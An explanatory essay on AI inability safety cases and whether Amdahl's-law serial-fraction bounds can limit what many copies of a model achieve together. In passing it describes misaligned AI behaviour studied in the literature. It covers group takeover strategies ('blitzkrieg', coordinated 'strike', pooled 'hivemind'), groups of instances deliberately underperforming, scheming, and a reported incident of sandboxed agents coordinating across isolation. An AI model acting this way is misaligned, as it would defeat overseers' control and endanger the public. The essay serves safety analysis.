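# Serial-fraction bounds in AI inability safety cases, and how they fail

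## Inability safety cases and the question of many instances

An inability argument claims that an AI model is safe because it could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. Developers support this claim with tests, usually of a single instance (one running copy of the model, with its own context and tools) or a small team of instances. In use, the same model may run as thousands of instances at once. A serial-fraction bound is one way to extend the test results to many instances. It relies on the fact that when part of a task has to happen in sequence, extra instances can shorten the task only so far. The bound is one part of a larger argument, which engineers call a safety case.

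A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), assurance in sectors such as energy and transport had until then mostly meant following rules about product design, and a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts that following rules made companies consider the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise, and the developer has to state the scope within which those reasons hold. For an AI model, the scope includes who can use it and for how long. The period the case covers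 is called the deployment window. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false comfort, since they are hard to write well and hard to review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer might make about advanced AI into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to credible AI advisers. They compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond, but who is in jail under a control argument and is an infant under an inability argument. Their inability argument has to hold even if someone runs the system on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources, which would allow them to run many copies.

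The standard argument begins with a red team, people who play the attacker, listing strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm. Since nobody should test those strategies directly, the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe and chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the dangerous strategies either. The developer must then show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on demonstrations of how to do them. The developer must also argue that this training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people it stands in for. None of these premises specifies how many instances of the model take the test.

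### From risk model to test result

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the inability argument in detail for cyberattacks. The top-level claim is that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this claim down into risk models, each combining an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps a person without technical training become as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer can concentrate on the risk models with the easiest attacks, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

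The developer derives proxy tasks from the risk model. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system, so that a computer can grade the answer. To interpret the scores, the template asks for measurements of how people of different skill do on the same exercises unaided. A threshold based on those measurements separates harmless scores from worrying ones. In the evaluation, the model works on the exercises alone, under some human oversight, or as an assistant to a human participant. If it stays below the threshold in each set-up, and if the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, the result supports the top claim through the claims between them.

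The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, vague near the top ("no unacceptable cyber risk") and specific near the bottom ("the model scored below the apprentice on this suite"). Evidence supports the lowest claims directly. Arguments connect the levels, and the most important here is substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. In this case, a claim about poor performance in the world is replaced with one about poor performance on the exercises. Every substitution depends on a side-claim that the two things are alike in the relevant respects, and this is usually the best place to look for flaws in an inability argument.

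Such a reader is looking for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim in the safety case might be false or unsupported. Goemans and colleagues include several in the template. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly on. A state may have better training data than the evaluators and use it to elicit more capability from the model. Scores on separate suites may not show what a model can do when it combines the skills. A finished safety case would include a mitigation for each defeater, often a threshold set well below the level of concern.

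All arguments of this form share another weakness, which is that they work only if every path to the harm requires the ability that the developer tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records surprise at an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. The argument was that a model that lacked stealth and situational awareness could do no harm by scheming, but nobody had proved that all the risk pathways required those two abilities. The larger safety case compensated by examining the pathways and adding controls. A group of instances may have a path to the harm that a single instance lacks, which would leave the same gap in the argument.

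### One instance tested, many deployed

Inability safety cases of this kind use evidence about one instance to support a claim about many, without stating that they do so. The top-level claim covers everything that all instances of a deployed model do during the deployment window, but the underlying result concerns one instance, or one instance and one person. Goemans and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in their conclusion, where they leave attacks of greater scale or frequency, and systems that act on their own, to further research. The illustrative safety case in Buhl and colleagues includes one buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and another for additional training, but none for the number of copies running at the same time.

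The omission matters because developers have an economic reason to run many instances of a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances. It also observes that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. A developer also cannot assume that instances will stay separate because they started that way. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes ended up coordinating research efforts that lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

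Clymer and colleagues recognised this difficulty in 2024 and discussed it at greater length than anyone else writing on safety cases at the time. They analyse the macrosystem, which is all the models, other software and people that a developer wants to deploy. Their example is OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. Nobody can analyse all of this at once, so they divide it into subsystems, such as one instance and its monitor. The developer then estimates the risk that some subsystem causes a catastrophe without meaningful help from the others, and separately the risk that several cause one together.

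For subsystems acting alone there is at least some arithmetic. A naive model gives each of n subsystems the same independent probability p of causing the catastrophe, and the total risk is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in ten thousand and n at ten thousand, this comes to about 63%. Clymer and colleagues think the model is too crude, partly because developers notice failed attempts and react to them. If the developer withdraws every instance as soon as it catches one competent attempt, the risk is the probability that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. For independent attempts, that probability is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)], which does not depend on n. They add that the attempts will not be independent if the systems learn from undetected attempts.

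An inability argument is a claim about p. If no single instance can cause the harm, p is zero, and so is the total, whether the developer runs ten instances or ten million. (A finite number of tests that the model fails cannot show that p is exactly zero, which is a separate problem.) But the formula covers only instances that act without each other's help, so even a proof that no single instance can cause the harm doesn't rule out harm from instances that cooperate.

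### Instances acting together

Clymer and colleagues call it "generally impractical" to apply their standard arguments to a large collection of AI systems. As an illustration, they ask the reader to imagine training a thousand systems to coordinate a takeover of a mock company, to see whether they could. They instead propose asking in sequence which strategies are easier for a group than for an individual, whether the systems could carry them out, and whether they would.

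Clymer and colleagues describe a few strategies that need many participants. In a "blitzkrieg", a large number of instances act at the same moment, before the developers can respond. In a "strike", instances that run hospitals or power grids threaten to stop working. The strategy most relevant to inability is the "hivemind", in which systems pool their intelligence. Clymer and colleagues point to the Apollo missions and to science as a whole, which no individual could have managed, and infer that a large collection of AI systems might, by sharing insights, develop a weapon that none of them could develop alone. If that is right, a safety case could correctly claim that no single system can develop such a weapon but wrongly conclude that the whole collection can't either.

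They propose measuring the quality of the research that AI systems produce as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, to find out how much a group gains. They recognize that systems might deliberately underperform when many of them work together, but think that inspecting a random sample of outputs would expose the worst of it. The proposal is a sensible way to learn whether groups gain anything at all, but it offers less support for a safety case. The largest group is a thousand times smaller than the millions in their own definition of a macrosystem, and a curve through three points is a weak guide to results that far beyond the last one.

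A developer might try to avoid the measurement by arguing that the instances could do it together but would not. That is no longer an inability argument, and recent experience also counts against it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from the July 2026 incident that misbehaviour among copies of one model can be highly correlated, so if one instance misbehaves in a given context, others probably will too.

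### What later work adds

Later work built on the 2024 papers. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise these papers from the perspective of traditional safety engineering, note that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built directly on the categories of Clymer and colleagues, and that the International AI Safety Report took its definition of a safety case from this literature. The treatment of groups did not spread in the same way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable patterns for four recurring problems: capabilities that developers discover only by testing, the lack of a fixed right answer to test against, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold. The number of instances is not among the four. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of how the AI safety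 and AI ethics literatures connect, found that the rarest theme was the idea that individual safety does not establish collective safety, with only six papers engaging with it across the two fields.

Work outside the safety case literature has gone further, and some of it is mathematical. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal by combining their capabilities even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, where each agent starts with one of the first two and having both unlocks the third. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route and adds that a system of agents is itself a bigger agent, so what holds for agents also holds for the system. The problem arises only when someone infers the safety of the whole system from the safety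 of its parts.

*A Logic of Inability* (2026) defines inability as the negation of a coalition's ability to bring something about. Under this definition, a group's inability implies the inability of any smaller group within it, but not of a larger group that contains it. If a thousand agents cannot achieve something, no hundred of them can. A developer who wants one result to cover every case should therefore show inability for the largest group that could realistically form, whereas testing a single instance covers only the smallest.

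It is less clear how far the non-compositionality proof applies to copies of one model. The proof concerns agents with different capabilities, whereas two instances with the same training and tools have the same capabilities, so combining them unlocks nothing new in that framework. Copies can still come to differ, however. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents with different tools and supporting software become specialists. Its harmless example is a financial report that no single agent could produce, so one agent coordinates while others search for filings, extract figures and run the analysis. But when a developer simply runs more identical instances, the group mainly gains working time and room to hold information. The worry about thousands of instances is then largely about how much work they can finish, and how soon.

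The evidence on that question is mixed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective capability (what a group can do together) may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interaction, if there is enough computing power. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) cites findings that agents which do well alone can do worse as a team, that teams can hold back their strongest member, and that more capable models gain less from working with others. These findings are evidence against assuming that a thousand instances do a thousand times the work. But they are poor grounds for a safety case, because they describe teams organised by present methods, and somebody may find a better method during the deployment window.

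### Why look for a theoretical bound

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together in a sandbox, in the configuration the developer means to deploy, and letting them interact over many rounds. This is good advice for a company that deploys a dozen agents in fixed roles. But a general-purpose model has no single configuration to test, and each test with thousands of instances on a long task is expensive.

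Suppose a developer paid for it anyway, and a thousand instances failed the proxy task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limit of present evaluation methods. An evaluation can prove that a capability exists, but a failure proves only that this attempt did not find it. The problem is worse for groups than for single instances, because the failure may come from how the evaluators divided the work, and there are vastly more ways to organise a thousand workers than to prompt one. A badly organised group of a thousand can even fail where a well-organised group of a hundred would succeed, so the downward inference from the logic of coalitions applies to what groups could do, not to what they did in a test.

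These objections would not apply to a limit that comes from the task itself. Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proof among the kinds of evidence a safety case may use, and some tasks seem to contain limits that remain however the workers are organised. If a vaccine trial has to follow its participants for six months after the last dose, a thousand instances cannot finish it in five months, however well they divide up the paperwork and the statistics. This is a serial bottleneck, a stretch of work in which each step must wait for the one before. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, uses the share of such work to calculate a ceiling on how much any number of workers can speed up the task. The ceiling would hold for groups of every size, including those too expensive to test. Because it limits only speed, a developer can use it to argue inability only where the safety case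 treats the task as dangerous if a group finishes it by some deadline.

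## Amdahl's law and how far it holds for teams of AI agents

Amdahl's law comes from splitting the time that one instance needs for a task into two parts. Call the whole time T₁. The serial fraction f is the share of T₁ that goes into steps that have to happen one after another, so those steps take f × T₁. The remaining (1 − f) × T₁ is work that several instances could share. If N instances share it equally, it takes (1 − f) × T₁ / N, while the serial steps take as long as before. The group's total time is therefore

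T_N = f × T₁ + (1 − f) × T₁ / N

Speedup is T₁ / T_N. Dividing top and bottom by T₁ gives

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / N)

As N grows, (1 − f) / N shrinks towards zero and the speedup rises towards its upper limit of 1/f. The group's time falls towards f × T₁, the minimum completion time.

Suppose one instance needs 100 hours to translate a large program into another programming language, and 10 of those hours go into steps that each need the result of the one before, so f is 0.1. Ten instances need 10 + 9 = 19 hours, a speedup of 5.3. A hundred instances need 10.9 hours (a speedup of 9.2), and a thousand need 10.09 hours (9.9). Going from one instance to ten saves 81 hours, and adding another 990 saves less than nine.

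| Serial fraction f | Speedup, 10 instances | 100 instances | 1,000 instances | Ceiling (1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91.0 | 500.3 | 1,000 |

Whether f is 0.01 or 0.001 hardly matters with ten instances but matters a great deal with a thousand. A developer therefore can't use a test with a small team to distinguish two tasks that would behave very differently in a large deployment. If the developer puts f at 0.01 when it is 0.001, they overstate the minimum completion time tenfold.

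### Assumptions behind the formula

The derivation is arithmetic, so the formula can go wrong only where a real task or group differs from the one in the derivation. A safety case needs a ceiling on speed that no real group can exceed, so only differences that make a group faster than the formula predicts are dangerous.

Coordination and uneven shares of work do not undermine Amdahl's law as an upper bound on speedup, because both make a group finish later than the formula predicts. The derivation leaves out the time that instances spend dividing up the work, reading each other's messages and repairing conflicts. It also assumes that the parallel work is split into N equal pieces for N equally fast workers. If one piece takes longer than the others, the other workers have to wait for it.

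Unequal workers can also push a group past the ceiling. If the serial steps go to an instance on faster hardware than the one the developer timed, they take less than f × T₁. The bound also holds only if the method and the task stay the same, because another method may have a shorter chain of steps, and f describes one particular task rather than a kind of work.

The derivation compares finishing times, so it also assumes that every step succeeds on the first attempt. If a step can fail, a single instance has to retry it sequentially, while a group can make several attempts at once and keep the first that succeeds. This assumption is a particular problem for inability arguments because they start from a model that failed the proxy task, and an instance that never finishes has no T₁. The developer then has to estimate f and T₁ from something else, such as the time human experts take.

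The formula also adds the serial time to the parallel time, which assumes that no instance can do shared work while the serial chain is running, but often some can. In the translation example, one instance could work through the 10-hour chain while nine others each did 10 of the remaining 90 hours of work. If none of that work had to wait for the chain, ten instances would finish in 10 hours instead of 19, and the speedup would be 10 instead of 5.3. So the formula doesn't always give an upper bound on the speedup for a given N. The limit of 1/f still holds, because the chain still takes 10 hours. A developer should therefore base a safety case on the minimum completion time, f × T₁, rather than on the speedup the formula gives for an expected number of instances.

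Even a correct ceiling limits only how fast one task can be finished. Engineers call the time to finish one task latency, and the number of tasks finished per day or month throughput. If one instance takes 100 hours to translate a program, a thousand instances can translate a thousand different programs in the same 100 hours. Amdahl's law allows this however large f is, so the ceiling does not limit harm that grows with the number of tasks finished.

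### The dispute of 1967 to 1988

The law goes back to Gene Amdahl's 1967 conference paper, "Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities". Amdahl argued for single processors because even a small share of serial work limits what any number of additional processors can contribute. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes how much doubt this argument still cast on machines with very many processors two decades later. A program with no serial work would run 1,024 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one, but only 91 times as fast if 1% of the work is serial, and 24 times as fast if 4% is.

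In late 1985 the computer scientist Alan Karp offered a prize to anyone who could show a speedup of at least 200 for a real scientific application on a general-purpose parallel machine. By Amdahl's law, this speedup is possible only if the serial fraction f is below 0.5%. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes the work at Sandia National Laboratories that won the prize.

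In the shorter note, Gustafson reports speedups that appear to refute Amdahl's law: 1,021 for an analysis of stress in beams, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow. (The range in the longer paper is 1,009 to 1,020.) He puts the serial share of these programs at 0.4 to 0.8%, for which the maximum speedup under Amdahl's formula is only about 110 to 200.

The explanation is that Sandia's researchers had made the problems bigger. Gustafson argued that nobody outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. An engineer who gets a larger machine uses it for a finer simulation and waits about as long as before. Loading the program and other serial work take roughly the same time for a large simulation as for a small one, so only the parallel part grows. Gustafson therefore started from the run on the parallel machine and asked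 how long one processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem. Let g be the serial share of the parallel run, and let that run take one unit of time. One processor would need g for the serial part and (1 − g) × N for the rest, so

scaled speedup = g + (1 − g) × N

With g = 0.1 and N = 100, this gives a speedup of 0.1 + 90 = 90.1, and the speedup has no ceiling as N grows. Gustafson credits the formula to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis, but it is now known as Gustafson's law.

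The team calculated this speedup from measurements of how much time the processors spent on communication and waiting, without timing a large problem on one processor. The largest surface-wave simulation covered a grid of 6,144 by 6,144 points, too much for a single processor's memory. In the team's worked example, a job takes 10,000 seconds, and the average processor loses 40 of them to work that a lone processor would not have to do. That is an efficiency of 99.6%, which on 1,024 processors gives a speedup of about 1,020. When the team kept the problem at a size that one processor could handle, the machine was 502 to 637 times as fast as one processor. This is still far above Karp's target, and it is the fairer comparison with Amdahl.

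Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas agree, although *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a technical report from May 1988, says that *Science* and major newspapers suggested the work had disproved Amdahl's law. In the example with N = 100, one processor would need 90.1 units of time, of which 0.1 is serial. The serial share of that single-processor run is 0.1 / 90.1, or about 0.11%. Putting that share into Amdahl's formula with N = 100 gives a speedup of 90.1, the same as Gustafson's formula gives. The confusion arises because f is a share of the single-processor run and g is a share of the parallel run, but Gustafson's note as printed used the letter s for both. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* makes the same distinction, and calls the old case against massively parallel machines a misuse of Amdahl's law.

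Amdahl's law fits a safety case built on a deadline, because the task stays the same size however many instances work on it. Gustafson's law describes how much more work can be done in the same time, so it doesn't imply that a fixed task would finish sooner. The 1988 work should still worry a developer, because it shows that a serial share thought to be unavoidable can be reduced. Gustafson and colleagues note that people commonly credited scientific programs with an unavoidable serial share of several percent. By reorganising the programs to cut waiting and communication, the team got the share down to between 0.06 and 0.1% at fixed problem size. Part of that remainder was not strictly serial work. The team estimated that exchanging data would add an overhead of about 40% when 1,024 processors split a problem sized for one, and anyone who calculates the serial fraction f from a measured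 speedup counts this overhead as serial.

### An experiment with teams of one to five agents

Amdahl's law was devised for computer processors, which do what a program tells them. AI agents (instances that work through a task in many steps, using tools) may misunderstand each other or abandon a job, so it is not obvious that the law should describe them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Agent Speedup" formula modelled on Amdahl's, but presents it as a rough design aid that still needs testing.

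Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison directly in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, with teams of one to five agents. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, to write a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data or a program that draws vector graphics. Every project had twenty subtasks, each requiring one Python function in its own file, written from a full specification and with the researchers' tests provided.

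The researchers varied how many subtasks formed a chain that had to be done in order. The highly parallel version had a chain of two and eighteen independent subtasks, the mixed version had a chain of ten, and the highly serial version had a chain of sixteen. They treated these as parallelizable shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so f is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. For a team of five, Amdahl's formula then gives speedups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. These values of f are shares of the subtask count, but the formula's f is a share of time, so they are exact only if all twenty subtasks take equally long.

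In the first experiment, the researchers assigned every subtask in advance and gave the whole chain to one agent. They ran each combination of project structure and team size five times and compared its wall-clock time with that of a single agent. Highly parallel projects gained most from extra agents, mixed ones gained less and highly serial ones gained hardly anything, which is the order that Amdahl's law predicts. Even on the highly parallel projects, the speedup was typically 2.19, significantly below the predicted value. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall. The Claude teams on their own were not significantly below the prediction, but this does not show that they reached it.

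Mieczkowski and colleagues conclude that Amdahl's law "provides a clear bound" on what such teams can gain. This is a little too strong, because their set-up allowed the overlap that the formula leaves out. In a mixed project, one agent could write the ten functions in the chain while a second wrote the ten independent ones. If all functions take equally long, an ideal pair finishes twice as fast as one agent, but the formula gives a pair a speedup of only 1.33. The length of each project's chain sets its true limit, which allows speedups of up to 10, 2 and 1.25. The teams therefore lost more to poor coordination than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

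The researchers decided which subtasks depended on which, and their software stopped agents from claiming a subtask until the earlier ones in the chain were complete. No team could have beaten the ceiling by working around a dependency, so the experiment is not evidence that real dependencies hold. One run in the appendix hints that these dependencies would not have held without the software. A Claude agent repeated the same message for thirteen rounds, reporting that it was still blocked on subtask 5 but that "All code for tasks 6–16 is written and tests pass". If the agent was right, it had written eleven functions of a supposedly serial chain while an earlier subtask was still incomplete. That is not surprising, since the specifications already stated each function's inputs and outputs. The researchers acknowledge that in real projects people have to infer dependencies or discover them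 along the way.

### When the agents organise themselves

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and negotiated by message. The median speedup across all runs was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work, so a typical self-organising team was slower than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

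The records show that agents lost time by trying to work on the same file at once, rewriting functions that a teammate had already finished, or starting a subtask before the work it depended on existed. In one Gemini team, all three agents claimed the same formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to three decimal places and another to two. Agents without work sent messages anyway. In one mixed project, 45% of replies achieved nothing, including an agent's offer to "stand by and cheer them on". The number of messages rose with team size, as it does in computer networks, where linking every pair of n machines takes on the order of n² connections.

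Letting agents choose their work reduced the delays caused by slow agents. The typical gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds per round when the researchers assigned the work, but 1.42 seconds in self-organising teams, where faster agents could pick up unfinished work. This did not make up for the disadvantages of self-organisation. As self-organising teams grew, they used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but got no faster.

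The figure of 0.88 probably makes these teams look better than they were. If a run did not finish within a set number of rounds, the researchers repeated it up to twice, and they left out runs that still failed. Self-organising teams needed 91 repeats, 60 of them with GPT-5.2, and teams with assigned work needed none. The formula assumes certain success, which holds here only because the researchers dropped the failures. The agents also reported their own subtasks complete, and the system did not check whether the tests passed, so the experiment measures how fast teams declared the work done.

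All of this makes teams slower, so the ceiling on speedup still holds. But it also makes a small team's speedup a poor way to estimate how parallel a task is. If a developer gave a highly parallel task to five agents who got in each other's way, and measured a speedup of 0.88, the task would look almost entirely serial.

### What coordination costs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied coordination on a larger scale, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never talk to each other, and a final step joins their outputs. In centralised teams, a lead agent hands out the work and checks it. In decentralised teams, all the agents debate. Hybrid teams have a lead agent, but members also talk directly to each other. A single agent needed 7.2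 rounds of reasoning on average. Independent teams needed 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more.

Whether this effort improved results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63% of the problems and single agents 35%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned recipe research, inventory checks and crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary. The researchers scored the two benchmarks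 almost equally for complexity (0.41 and 0.42), and they attribute the opposite results to whether the work divides into independent parts.

This fits the idea behind Amdahl's law but doesn't test it, because Kim and colleagues measured how many problems a team solved, not how fast. They gave teams and single agents the same total budget of tokens, so each member of a team of four had about a quarter of the lone agent's budget. That design is right for someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but it is less informative about a group in which each added instance brings its own computing power. The researchers found that beyond three or four agents, each member had too little budget left to reason well. This limit would move if the budget grew with the team.

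The evidence about team size is also thin. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the average number of reasoning rounds grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72, and used it to predict about 157 rounds for ten agents. Extending the curve to a thousand agents gives some 400,000 rounds, but that figure is unreliable because the largest team in the study had nine members. In that part of the study, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of up to five. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated for days in July 2026 are evidence that groups of that size can function, but the incident provides no speedup measurement to compare with Amdahl's law.

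A developer might hope that coordination costs will do what a serial bottleneck does, and keep large groups slow. *SquidAgent*, a system from October 2026, is a reason not to count on it. Its designers, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, separate two costs that a team pays and a single agent avoids. Re-exploration is the effort that each worker spends rediscovering what the lead agent already knows, such as earlier decisions about the design. Alignment is the effort of making separately written pieces consistent. Running a batch of subtasks in parallel saves time only if

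time of the slowest subtask + re-exploration + alignment < sum of all subtask times

Suppose four chapters of a manual take ten minutes each, or forty minutes in sequence. In parallel they take ten minutes plus the overhead of re-exploration and alignment, so the team is faster if that overhead is less than thirty minutes.

*SquidAgent* aims to reduce both overheads. Each worker starts as a copy of the lead agent's session, so its context already contains everything the lead agent has read and decided. The lead agent also writes down shared conventions for names, formats and interfaces before the workers start. A scheduler then estimates both sides of the inequality for each batch and runs it in parallel only if the expected saving is large enough. On nine writing and programming projects, the system finished on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the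 same model.

The researchers tested how much the copied sessions contribute by switching them off on four of the projects. Output fell by 28%, from 42.9 to 30.9 words per second. This measures re-exploration only indirectly, because nobody timed the rediscovery itself and words per second also depends on the length of the finished documents. But document length alone is hard to credit for so large a loss. Output fell by 24% without the shared conventions, and by 32% when the system ran every batch in parallel regardless of the estimates. In one textbook project, for example, the team was faster when it wrote the four final appendices one after another, because they had to cite theorems by their exact numbers.

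A new AI instance can be copied from an existing session and begin with everything the others know. A human engineer who joins a software project needs weeks to learn this, which is a large part of why adding people to a late project tends to delay it further, as Frederick Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month*. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that a more structured team can keep coordination overhead under control as the number of agents grows. The overheads that Kim and colleagues measured are therefore specific to particular ways of organising teams of 2025 models, and they may not last through a deployment window.

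There is a further reason why overhead cannot replace the ceiling, and it would apply even if nobody ever improved on present methods. Add a coordination cost to the formula, so that each instance after the first costs the group a fraction c of the single-instance time:

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / N + c × (N − 1))

With f = 0.1 and c = 0.001, speedup peaks at about 6.3 with thirty instances and then falls. At a thousand instances it is 0.91, so they would finish the task more slowly together than one instance would alone. But someone running a thousand instances can still get the peak speedup by putting thirty on the task and leaving the others idle or giving them other work.

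## The argument from a serial bottleneck, premise by premise

Without coordination costs to rely on, a developer is left with the minimum completion time, f × T₁. Getting from that minimum to a claim about safety takes six premises. In their strongest form they are:

- P1. One instance working alone would need time T₁ to finish the task.
- P2. At least a fraction f of that time goes into steps that must happen one after another.
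- P3. Any group of instances must do the same work in the same order.
- P4. More instances help only by saving time.
- P5. The task is dangerous only if somebody finishes it within a deadline D, and f × T₁ is longer than D.
- P6. All of this stays true throughout the deployment window.

The conclusion is that running more instances adds no new danger.

To check that this follows, take a group of any size. By P1 and P2, the serial steps take one instance at least f × T₁. By P3, the group has to go through the same steps in the same order, so it also needs at least f × T₁. By P5, that is longer than D, so the group finishes too late to be dangerous. This shows only that no group can finish this particular task in time. P4 extends the result to danger in general, because if extra instances can only save time, and cannot save enough of it, they add no danger. P6 extends the result from the day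 of the test to the whole deployment window.

P3 has to cover speed as well as order, because faster hardware could shorten the serial steps. For the bound to hold, a group must do each serial step no faster than the instance the developer timed. The developer needs only lower bounds on T₁ and f, because a longer task or a larger serial fraction only makes the group finish later.

### A 400-day software project

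Suppose a company wants to replace its billing system, and one instance would need 400 days for the job. Moving the live customer records takes 80 of those days and has to happen in stages, because each stage starts from the records the previous one produced. f is therefore 80/400, or 0.2. The other 320 days go into writing and testing modules, which several instances could share. For illustration, suppose also that finishing the system within 60 days counted as dangerous.

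Sixteen instances need 80 + 320/16 = 100 days. A thousand need 80 + 320/1000, or about 80.3 days, and no number of instances can finish in less than 80 days.

| Instances | Days with f = 0.2 | Days if nothing were serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 160 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 83.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 80.3 | 0.4 |

The middle column comes from Amdahl's formula, which assumes that serial and parallel work don't overlap. If four instances write modules while a fifth moves the records, they could finish in 80 days, so the safety case should use 80 days rather than 100.

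That leaves a margin of 20 days over the deadline, which disappears if T₁ is really 300 days or if f is really 0.15. Smaller errors in both can also eliminate it. If T₁ is 350 days and f is 0.17, the minimum is 59.5 days and the group can meet the deadline.

### What each premise contributes

If the developer knows f but not T₁, they know that no group can be more than five times as fast as one instance, but not whether that is fast enough. T₁ also depends on what counts as an instance. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) could not establish whether "AI model" in Google DeepMind's safety case meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and supporting software. In a case built on a serial bottleneck, that ambiguity would leave T₁ undefined, since the same model may work twice as fast with better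 tools.

P2 accounts for the difference between the two right-hand columns of the table. If none of the work had to be serial, seven instances would finish the billing system in 57 days and meet the deadline. The premise is easy to get wrong because people mistake the usual order of work for a necessary one.

Without P3, the 80-day figure applies to only one way of doing the project. A group that reorganised the work around a 50-day chain could finish in time even if every figure in the original plan were correct.

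Without P4, the result applies only to one task, not to danger in general. A thousand instances trying many routes at once may find one that a single instance would never have found, and the developer has no T₁ for a route nobody thought of.

P5 claims that there is a real deadline and that, by arithmetic, even a large group would miss it. If the arithmetic fails, a large enough group may meet the deadline. There is no real deadline if the finished product does as much harm after 80 days as after 60, and in that case the bound limits only how soon the harm could come and does not prevent it.

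A developer's own work is more likely to undermine P6 than any other premise. Barrett and colleagues similarly object that DeepMind is trying to build some of the abilities that would invalidate its case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because those abilities are useful in a product. Developers even more obviously want speed. Suppose that 40 of the 80 serial days are the instance's own thinking and the other 40 are spent waiting for the records system. An instance that thinks twice as fast cuts the chain to 60 days, which no longer exceeds the deadline. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a preprint that applies Amdahl's law to work with AI agents, Liang (2026) concedes that a system that thought 100 times as fast as a human researcher could get through a year of serial insights in a few days.

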